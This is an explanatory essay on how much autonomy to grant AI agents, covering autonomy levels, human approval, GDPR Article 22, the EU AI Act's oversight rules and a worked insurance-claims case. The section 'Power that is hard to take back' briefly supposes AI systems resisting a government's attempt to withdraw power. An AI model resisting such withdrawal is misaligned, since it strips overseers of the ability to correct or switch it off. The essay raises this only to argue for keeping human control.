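# How much autonomy to grant AI systems: deciding for clients and for public policy

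## What it means to grant an AI system autonomy

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which its design lets it act without a person's involvement. How much to grant has become a practical question with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take several steps, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. A tool is any software function the system can call, such as a database search, an email account or a payment service. Older programs mostly followed steps that a programmer had set in advance. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so whoever deploys it must decide which ones it may take on its own and which need a person's approval first. Companies decide this for their own agents, while legislatures and regulators set rules for everyone by forbidding some arrangements and attaching conditions to others.

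Lawyers faced the question of what counts as autonomy earlier, with cars. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, distinguishes automated functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises, from autonomous driving, which needs no input from a driver. This distinction helps, but "autonomous" still has several meanings. People use it to describe a system that is clever, one that has access to many other systems, or one that nobody is supervising.

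### Capability, range of action and autonomy

Capability is how well a system performs, usually measured on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Range of action is what a system's tools and permissions allow it to do, whether or not a person is involved. Neither determines how often the system has to stop for a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that this is a design decision. With the same model, tools and computer, a developer can build an agent that checks with its user before every action or one that never checks.

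Their example of the difference is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its range of action is tiny, but if it runs in the background all day with nobody looking, its autonomy is high. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping for feedback is the reverse case. (Feng and colleagues call range of action "agency".) Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the country's regulator for the digital sector, uses the term "action-space", and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the two scales with a software engineering agent in four versions:

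| | Narrow range of action | Wide range of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Lists the folders, but needs approval to open a particular file | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **High autonomy** | Reads any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases fixes unaided |

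An employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature before doing it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work at ExxonMobil, build on this comparison in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They describe two deployed systems that the company deliberately holds one level below what the systems can do. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It could run the whole repair alone, but a supervisor approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data later in the process. The other helps engineers who must go through roughly 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and equipment of the wrong size can't be corrected once a crew has installed it down a well.

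Capability, range of action and autonomy can be chosen separately, but a sensible choice about one depends on the others. Zheng and colleagues limit autonomy by capability, so a system they rate as a "junior operator" can be given supervised work at most. Feng and colleagues allow that a fairly weak agent can run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Zheng and colleagues say something similar in passing, which is in tension with their own limit. Safin and Balta (2026) probably give the better account in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They argue that as autonomy rises, a person has fewer chances to correct an error, so the range of action should shrink to what the system can handle reliably by itself. On their account, a weak agent running alone is tolerable because its range of action is narrow.

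The confusion has practical consequences. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests for agents, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Buyers misread these scores if they use them to judge how much an agent can do unsupervised. The scores also leave out how people will use the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded from usage data of late 2025 and early 2026 that people gave its agents less latitude than the models could handle. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, but ExxonMobil's two systems fit the same pattern.

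### Five roles for the person

Feng and colleagues sort autonomy into five levels by the role left to the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request. They illustrate each level with the same agent, which can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. In the example, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

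At level 1 the user is an **operator** and does the planning. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarizes a report on request, and offers code completions when the user starts on a dataset. It takes no action unless the user invokes it or accepts a suggestion.

At level 2, where the user is a **collaborator**, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. They divide the work, with the agent reading and summarising reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent runs into a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time, for instance if they notice that the agent has invented a reference.

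At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a **consultant**. The user can pause the work, comment on it and request changes, but may no longer be able to take over and do it themselves. For example, the user might object that the number-crunching should wait until the research questions are settled, and the agent would then rewrite its plan.

At level 4, the user is an **approver**, who can see the agent's plan but cannot influence it. The agent chooses its own sources and datasets. It stops only when it cannot continue, for example at a login page, or when it reaches an action that needs the user's approval. The user can list some of these actions beforehand. Before writing up its findings, the agent proposes a short bullet-pointed report and waits for a yes or no, whereas a level 3 agent would ask what sort of report the user wanted.

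At level 5 the user is an **observer**. The user submits a request and receives a finished report with code and charts. While the system works, the user can read the activity log, but the only remaining control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

Human approval means that an action waits until a person allows it. Level 4 requires approval only for selected actions. Human monitoring means that the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Level 5 provides only monitoring. Human review covers approval, monitoring and any checking that people do afterwards.

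The levels describe a design, and people do not always behave as the design assumes. Driving has its own scale, from zero to five, and Chesterman describes an Uber test car that was in theory at level two, where the human must watch the road throughout. In March 2018 it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Police concluded that the safety driver had most likely been streaming a television show. Feng and colleagues count a similar failure in office work, approvers who click yes without reading, among their unsolved problems. They also suggest that outside bodies could certify the highest level at which an agent may run.

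### One agent, many permissions

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that most span a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent operates at levels 2 to 4 and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while an employee configures an agent and can reach level 5 once that agent is live and starts whenever a database entry changes. Several browser agents run freely except at a few risky points, mainly logins and payments.

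A deployer sets an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action. The same agent may read files freely but need approval to make payments. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, messages to other people and payments. A deployer can also vary the requirement within one kind of action, for example by requiring approval only for payments above a set amount.

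Dayos, a Singapore software company whose case IMDA published, offers an example from an ordinary IT department. It scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, go to the agent, which proposes a fix and adjusts it until the employee who raised the ticket confirms. No engineer is involved, though a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent works out the likely cause and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which are security changes and releases of new software to live systems. IMDA reports a saving in licence fees but no error rates, so the case is evidence that a company can run such tiers, but not that Dayos assigned tickets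 to the right ones.

### What matters about an action

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including its computing cost. Five features matter most for deciding whether an action needs a person's approval: how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects, how fast the system acts, and how soon somebody notices an error.

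Severity is the obvious one. A wrong payment does more damage than a clumsy summary of an internal meeting.

A reversible action is one that people can undo with little effort or expense before it does lasting harm. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so a payment is just as hard to recall after a director has approved it. Engineers can sometimes make an action more reversible by having the agent write to a draft record. A mistake then does little harm until someone commits the draft to the official record. Some actions are easy to reverse technically but still have lasting legal effects. If a database entry formed a contract, changing the entry back does not remove the obligations.

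An action can also stop being reversible as time passes. Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs to drilling data as reversible, but they keep a supervisor over them partly because a bad repair can degrade the data without anyone noticing. The team can undo the repair if someone spots the problem before other systems have used the bad data, but perhaps not afterwards. An action that is reversible in principle, but whose errors stay hidden for months, should be classed as irreversible.

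Scale and speed multiply any harm an agent does. An agent that misreads a clause will tend to misread it in every file that contains it, and may process many files before anyone checks. IMDA warns that agents act so fast that it is hard to catch an unauthorised action before it does damage.

Most of what agents do is harmless by these measures. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) as irreversible. But it relied on Claude, its own model, to classify them, and close to half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test work before release. Agents at a hospital or an insurer would take a different mix of actions.

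### The people involved, and the two questions

The developer is whoever builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes, and is usually the client when a lawyer advises on these matters. A third party is someone affected by the agent who has no contract about its use. In practice, different firms may supply the model, the platform and the tools, and one firm may fill several of these roles.

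None of them sees the whole system. Staufer and colleagues observe that the maker of a platform for business agents cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it, while the deployer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The third party knows even less. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI. The five levels do not help much here, because they measure the user's involvement, not the third party's. A level 1 agent, whose user directs every move, can still harm someone whom nobody consulted.

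A deployer's adviser must work out what the law currently allows a particular client to do with a particular agent, what the client could lose if the agent goes wrong, and what the client must record to justify the decision later. The policymaker has to decide what to forbid, permit or make conditional for everyone, including careless deployers and uses that do not exist yet. For the policymaker, Chesterman usefully distinguishes three public concerns: managing risk, as with driverless cars; the morality of handing certain decisions to a machine at all, as with autonomous weapons; and the legitimacy of a public authority delegating its powers to an algorithm. A lower error rate does much to address the concern about risk, but much less to address the other two.

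### The insurer case

An insurer that sells household policies wants an AI agent to handle claims for burst pipes, storm damage and theft. The insurer is the deployer, and another company developed the agent. The agent reads the claim form, the photographs and the policy, requests missing documents and works out what the policy covers. Its tools would also let it pay, reduce or refuse the claim and write to the claimant with the result. A claims handler currently makes those decisions, and the insurer must choose which of them, if any, the agent may make without human approval. An overpayment costs the insurer money, and its accounts will record the loss. A wrongful refusal can leave a family without heating, and the insurer may never learn of the mistake if the family gives up instead of complaining. A wrongful reduction may be the hardest to notice, since the claimant does get a payment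 and may have no idea what the full sum should have been. A neighbour whose ceiling came down in the same leak may also be waiting on the decision, despite having no contract with the insurer.

People hold four views on what this insurer should do and what the law should allow. Some think people must keep the important decisions, even where the system performs well. Others would grant autonomy in steps, extending it as evidence of safe performance comes in and withdrawing it if the evidence worsens. A third group would let deployers choose freely and make them pay for any harm that results. A fourth thinks AI should decide wherever it does better than people, so anyone who insists on a human decision should have to justify it.

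## The view that people must keep the important decisions

Most people who hold this view want a person to approve consequential decisions, or at least be able to override them. A smaller group wants to reserve certain decisions for people, whatever an AI system's safeguards or track record. The idea is older than modern AI. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. European law has since extended a milder version of the rule to private companies, and part of it already binds the insurer.

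### A prohibition with exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

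A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decision, since its clients chose whom to lend to. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its score a preparatory step, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

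Under the CJEU's reading, Article 22 applies only when three conditions hold: there is a decision, a term the court reads broadly; the decision is based solely on automated processing; and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The second condition is likely to cause the insurer the most trouble. If a claims handler signs 99% of the agent's refusals without opening the file, a claimant would have a good argument that the agent made the decision and that Article 22 applies despite the signature. SCHUFA does not settle the point, because it concerned one company's score and another company's decision. The ruling also depended heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. Still, a regulator who followed the same reasoning would ask how often handlers overrule the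 agent and what they look at before signing. The ruling applies more directly if the insurer buys fraud scores from an outside firm and refuses nearly everyone who scores badly, because the firm selling the scores would then be in SCHUFA's position.

The third condition is easier. Refusing or reducing a claim has a legal effect because it determines what the claimant receives under a contract. Paying the claim in full does too, and Article 22 has no exemption for decisions that benefit the claimant, although someone who receives the full amount has little reason to complain. A request for a missing photograph probably falls below the threshold, unless the claim lapses when the claimant fails to reply.

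If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU called this a prohibition in principle, which means the insurer can't simply wait for a claimant to object. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

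The contract exception seems to suit insurance, but it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". Claims handlers do this work today, so the insurer would struggle to show that automation is necessary and not just cheaper. It would have a better case after a major storm, when thousands of claims arrive in a week and handlers could not pay them in a reasonable time. Consent is also a weak basis, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given. A claimant with a flooded kitchen who can choose between the agent today and a handler in six weeks does not have much freedom to refuse the agent.

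Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the insurer must at least let the claimant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. An automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such as health information, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Household claims can include such data, for example when a claimant mentions a child's asthma to get the boiler repaired sooner.

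### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the old position, under which a firm could automate a significant decision only if an exception applied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. Firms may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Restrictions like the old ones still apply to sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a British insurer can't avoid the rules either by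 having an employee sign off on decisions without reviewing them. But it can let an AI agent refuse a claim for a burst pipe without showing that automation is necessary, while its Irish subsidiary needs an exception.

The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission presented them as simplification that would preserve the existing standard of protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition into a conditional permission. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception. A firm could then rely on it even where a person could have made the decision, which would remove the insurer's main obstacle.

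The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted the change to Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change appeared to have been dropped from the Council's first compromise text, but several more drafts followed. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two must negotiate. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* points out that the existing rules stay fully in force until they finish. An insurer that deploys its agent this winter must therefore comply with Article 22 as it stands, and would be unwise to sign a long contract that only makes sense if the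 Commission's version passes.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter through the design of the system. It applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Article 14 requires developers (the Act calls them providers) to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an official online edition of the Act, describes what the overseer must be in a position to do:

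- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, though supporters of human decision-making sometimes cite it as if it did. It requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, and for some systems human monitoring may be enough.

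The EU AI Act requires human approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception can remove the protection from many of the people who need it most.

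Article 14 also depends on cooperation between companies. The developer can build oversight into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between them. The developer must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but it does not run the claims department, set its targets or decide how many files each handler processes a day. Awareness may not help much, either. The case for requiring human approval depends heavily on whether reviewers catch the machine's errors, which is an empirical question.

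### The delay

Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national supervisory bodies were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

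The Commission wanted the rules to start applying only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Parliament and the Council both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can plan for a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, either companies will have to comply without them or the legislators will have to amend the law a second time.

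According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 becomes subject to the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. That is harder with AI agents than with most software, because developers keep replacing the underlying models, and it would be difficult to argue that a system with a new model has an unchanged design.

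These rules may not cover the insurer. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk service. In insurance, the Act's high-risk list, as adopted in 2024, covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and Cuatrecasas mentions no extension to household claims among the 2026 amendments. If the list does cover a client's system, the Act applies even if the developer is American, because it covers providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For household claims, Article 14 is best treated as a sensible checklist, and Article 22 of the GDPR as the rule the insurer could break.

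### Decisions that no AI system should take

In *Are there any decisions which AI should never take?*, the barrister Turner separates the question in his title from the more familiar question of how an AI system should take difficult decisions. He was writing around 2020, when most companies' AI principles were too vague to answer either. People who think there are decisions AI should never take have to say which ones, and this has proved difficult.

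Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take one of the broadest positions in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give up, from a model whose output has no effect on how a program runs to an agent that writes and executes its own code. After considering values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, they conclude that the risks to people grow as the system gains control. For instance, an agent needs more access to someone's personal data to do more on its own, and an early mistake can affect everything it does next. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People checked other warning systems and found no attack.

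The missile example is a persuasive case for human control of missiles, but few office tasks share all of its features: an irreversible action, independent evidence to check against and just enough time to check it. The ranking also fails to separate range of action from autonomy, since an agent that writes and runs code may still need approval before it releases anything. Mitchell and colleagues have good reason to oppose a wide range of action with nobody able to intervene. Their evidence that risk rises with autonomy supports caution, but to justify a ban they would also have to show that the benefits could never be worth the risk, and for many dull, reversible tasks they plainly are.

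The use of lethal force is a much stronger candidate for a decision that people must keep. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that never hit the wrong target, because nobody would have weighed the life of the person it killed. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. But the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike.

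Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the decision. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, too little time for anyone to approve each shot, so the captain decides beforehand to switch the defence system on. Most people would accept that as human control. The same reasoning seems much less acceptable when an officer activates a weapon that will spend hours searching a town for men who match a description. A rule that "a person must decide to use force" would permit both. To exclude the second, the rule has to specify how long the weapon may operate, over what area and against which targets.

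Governments have committed to less than their announcements suggest. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even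 a written agreement would have been weak, because an officer who switches on a weapon is "involved" in whatever it does hours later.

### The dispute over superintelligence

In the same month, AI companies argued over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, but neither named Anthropic.

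Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He also said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

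These companies compete with one another. Wang and Altman can easily support human control in general terms, but they would find it harder to list the decisions they would refuse to automate for a paying customer. Amodei's distinction is more useful, but many decisions fall between driving a car and governing a country. Deciding one household claim is clearly a task. But if the same model decided nearly every household claim in a country, it would in effect set the terms on which people recover from a fire or a flood, without a vote by any legislature.

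### Someone to hold responsible

Those who want people to keep the important decisions often begin with responsibility. Turner notes that the law mostly governs people's choices, which leaves gaps when an AI system causes harm through a choice that its users and programmers didn't foresee. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a sharper version of this argument about weapons. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for its choices, and pointless to punish the machine.

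The argument is weaker when the deployer is a company. The insurer must pay a valid claim whether a human handler or an AI agent refused it, so it is clear who owes the money under the policy. Liability for other harms is harder to settle, but legislators can assign it to a company without requiring a person to approve every decision.

Adding a person can even misplace the blame. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She shared the blame, but Uber had designed a job that involved monitoring, for hours, a system that usually needed no help. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, for operators like her who take the blame for a system over which they had little control. A claims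 handler with 90 seconds per file is in a similar position. If the aim is to hold someone responsible, the insurer would do better to name a senior manager who answers for the agent's decisions as a whole and has the power to switch it off.

### A human decision or a human appeal?

The argument from dignity starts from the experience of the person affected by a decision. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, connects the article's prohibition with human dignity and with protecting people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine decision. Suppose a claimant reported a leak two weeks late because she was in hospital. A human handler can understand why that matters and waive the deadline. A good AI agent may waive it too, perhaps more consistently than a tired handler would, so the argument can't depend on better outcomes. It has to rest on the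 claim that people who are refused something important are owed consideration by another person.

It doesn't follow that a person must make the first decision. Even Article 22 allows the system to decide under the contract and consent exceptions, as long as the claimant can then reach a human being. Speed camera fines similarly get little or no individual thought until a driver objects, and few drivers regard this as an affront to their dignity. An appeal may even get more consideration than a first decision, because the person hearing it has the claimant's own account and a specific complaint to think about, while the handler making the first decision may have only a form.

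A serious weakness of appeals, though, is that the person who was wronged has to do the work. Someone who is ill, busy or bad at writing letters may give up. A claimant may not realize that the agent wrongly reduced their payment. Appeals also take time, and a family may go without heating in January while it waits.

A human appeal seems to be enough when the person knows what the system decided and why, can easily reach someone with the authority to change it, and won't suffer lasting harm in the meantime. Many insurance decisions could meet those conditions if the insurer made an effort, but decisions to use lethal force never could. Accusations of fraud also fail to meet them, though less obviously, because insurers share records of suspected fraud, and other companies can see the accusation before anyone hears the appeal. The claim to be heard by a person before the decision is also strongest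 when the decision is about someone's honesty, as it is here. Some lawyers and philosophers would object to all of this because they believe people have a right to the most accurate decision available, even if a machine makes it.

### Mistakes at scale

An agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Suppose an insurer has 40 handlers who each decide 1,000 claims a year, and an exclusion clause matters in 2% of claims. A handler who misreads the clause gets 20 claims wrong. An agent that handles the whole caseload and misreads it gets 800 wrong and sends all 800 claimants the same confidently worded letter.

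This is a good reason to worry about the agent, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each claim. Each of the 800 refusals may look reasonable on its own, especially to a handler who learned the clause from the same misleading handbook. The pattern becomes visible when someone compares refusals across the caseload or sees that complaints about one clause have doubled. Consistency also makes the mistake easier to correct once the insurer has found it. The insurer can search for all 800 claims, correct them and fix the agent, whereas the errors of 40 handlers are scattered through the files and may never be found. So the argument from scale mainly supports checking samples, watching for patterns and limiting how many claims the agent may refuse before someone reviews its work. Having handlers approve every refusal adds a separate safeguard only if they form their own view of the policy.

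### Power that is hard to take back

Handing a type of decision to an AI system may be hard to reverse, even when each decision the system makes is not. If the insurer dismisses its handlers, in three years it may have nobody left who can judge a disputed storm claim, so it could switch the agent off but not do the work itself. Any handlers kept on to hear appeals would also have less and less experience of ordinary claims to compare the appeals with.

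The same worry underlies much of the concern about superintelligence, where the stakes are far higher. A government that relied on AI systems to run its administration, economy and defence might find that it could not withdraw the power it had given them, either because nothing would work without them or because they resisted. Nobody can show in advance that a particular delegation of power would be permanent, but it would be reckless to find out by trying.

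The argument justifies keeping the ability to take decisions back from AI systems. That requires trained people, working alternatives and occasional practice in using them. An insurer that automates most claims keeps this ability if a capable team handles a random share of them. Having someone approve every output does not preserve it if that person could no longer do the job. When AI systems would control weapons or public institutions, a society may be unable to correct a mistake, so reserving those decisions for people is safer even if the systems look reliable.

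### What this view advises the insurer

Someone who holds this view would let the agent do most of the preparation. It could collect documents, read the policy, work out the likely cover and draft the letter. It could also approve emergency repairs up to a fixed sum, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money but still spares a family a week without heating. For the same reason, it could automatically pay straightforward claims in full, though in the EU the insurer should first record which exception to Article 22 it relies on.

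A handler would decide every refusal and every reduction. The handler needs the file, enough time to read it and the authority to disagree with the agent, and the insurer should record how often handlers do disagree. If they almost never do, either the agent is excellent or handlers are approving its decisions without judging the claims themselves, and the insurer should find out which before a regulator asks. Letters about reduced payments should show the full sum claimed, each deduction and the reason for it, and the name and telephone number of someone who can change the result.

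Only a senior member of staff who has spoken to the claimant could accuse them of fraud or cancel a policy for dishonesty. The agent could point out inconsistencies, but it should not produce a fraud score that everyone then follows, because that would repeat the situation in SCHUFA within the insurer's own claims department.

If the neighbour with the collapsed ceiling claims directly against the policyholder's liability cover, the insurer's decision affects her, but the contract exception does not apply because she has no contract with the insurer. A person must decide her claim unless a specific law authorises the automated decision or she explicitly consents to it.

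Having people review refusals costs money and delays some claimants. A valid claim that the agent wrongly marks for refusal must wait for a handler, and after a storm the wait may be long. The insurer can shorten it by hiring more handlers or by narrowing the grounds on which the agent may recommend refusal. If handlers start approving refusals in batches to save time, the insurer will still be paying for human review, but no person will be deciding each claim.

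## The view that autonomy should be granted in steps

Supporters of this view would also require close human approval for a new agent, but only at first. The deployer lets the agent do more without approval if it proves reliable, and takes some of that freedom back if it starts to fail. Employers already treat people this way. An insurer might let a new claims handler settle claims of up to £1,000, raise the limit to £5,000 after a good year, and lower it again after a run of bad decisions.

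The view appeals to people who disagree about how good AI is. People who expect agents to do badly and people who expect them to outperform handlers can both accept a trial, as long as they agree beforehand on what would count as success.

### How a staged grant works

The deployer first chooses a level of autonomy for one kind of action. The insurer's agent, for example, might recommend payments for burst pipes, with a handler approving each one. The insurer already employs handlers, so if it starts too cautiously, it loses little more than a few months' savings.

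The next step is a trial that limits the possible losses. For example, the agent might spend three months paying up to 50 burst-pipe claims a day, each of £500 or less, without approval. Even if every payment were wrong, the insurer would lose at most £25,000 a day. Refusals need a different kind of trial, because claimants bear the loss from a wrong refusal and that loss has no such limit. The agent could record which claims it would have refused, while handlers decide the same claims without seeing its answers.

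The insurer should write down the threshold for granting the agent more autonomy before the trial starts, since it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the agent achieved was good enough. It has to specify what counts as an error, such as whether a payment that is £20 too high does, and how many decisions the trial must cover, which depends largely on how rare errors are.

If the agent passes, the insurer can raise the limit, add another type of claim or remove a checkpoint. It should make only one of these changes at a time. If it raises the limit to £2,000 and adds storm damage in the same week, and errors then rise, it won't know which change caused the increase.

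The trigger for withdrawing autonomy is hard to design. Once handlers stop approving payments, the insurer no longer finds out when they would have disagreed with the agent, so it has to keep checking a random sample. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 200 payments a month, so that it expects about two errors. If it suspends the agent after three errors in a month, it will suspend a sound agent by chance in about one month in three, and managers will soon learn to ignore the alarm. Raising the trigger to six errors reduces false alarms to about one month in 60. The check will still catch a jump in the error rate to 4% within the first month about four times in five, but it will take between four and five months on average to catch a rise to 2%. Larger samples improve these figures but cost more. The figures also assume, optimistically, that reviewers recognise every error they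 see.

Some errors should suspend the agent on their own, whatever the monthly count. A payment to a stranger's bank account is an obvious one.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who devised the five levels of autonomy, propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may run. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models, or a company. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the certificate is added to its metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. If it fails, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again.

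A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting. It lapses if the developer gives the agent a tool that can alter a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then apply again, though the certifier can work faster if the change is small. The rule is sound but demanding. If a developer replaces the model every few months and each trial takes three months, an insurer's agent would be on trial most of the time. Running old claims through the new version would help, because the insurer already knows how those claims turned out.

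The tests would show that a level 3 agent consults its user, but not that it makes good decisions, so buyers could easily read too much into a certificate. Feng and colleagues leave the quality of decisions to a separate safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They also make no provision for revoking a certificate after an accident. Certificates would need a performance threshold, and someone would need the power to revoke them, before they could meet the requirements of the staged view.

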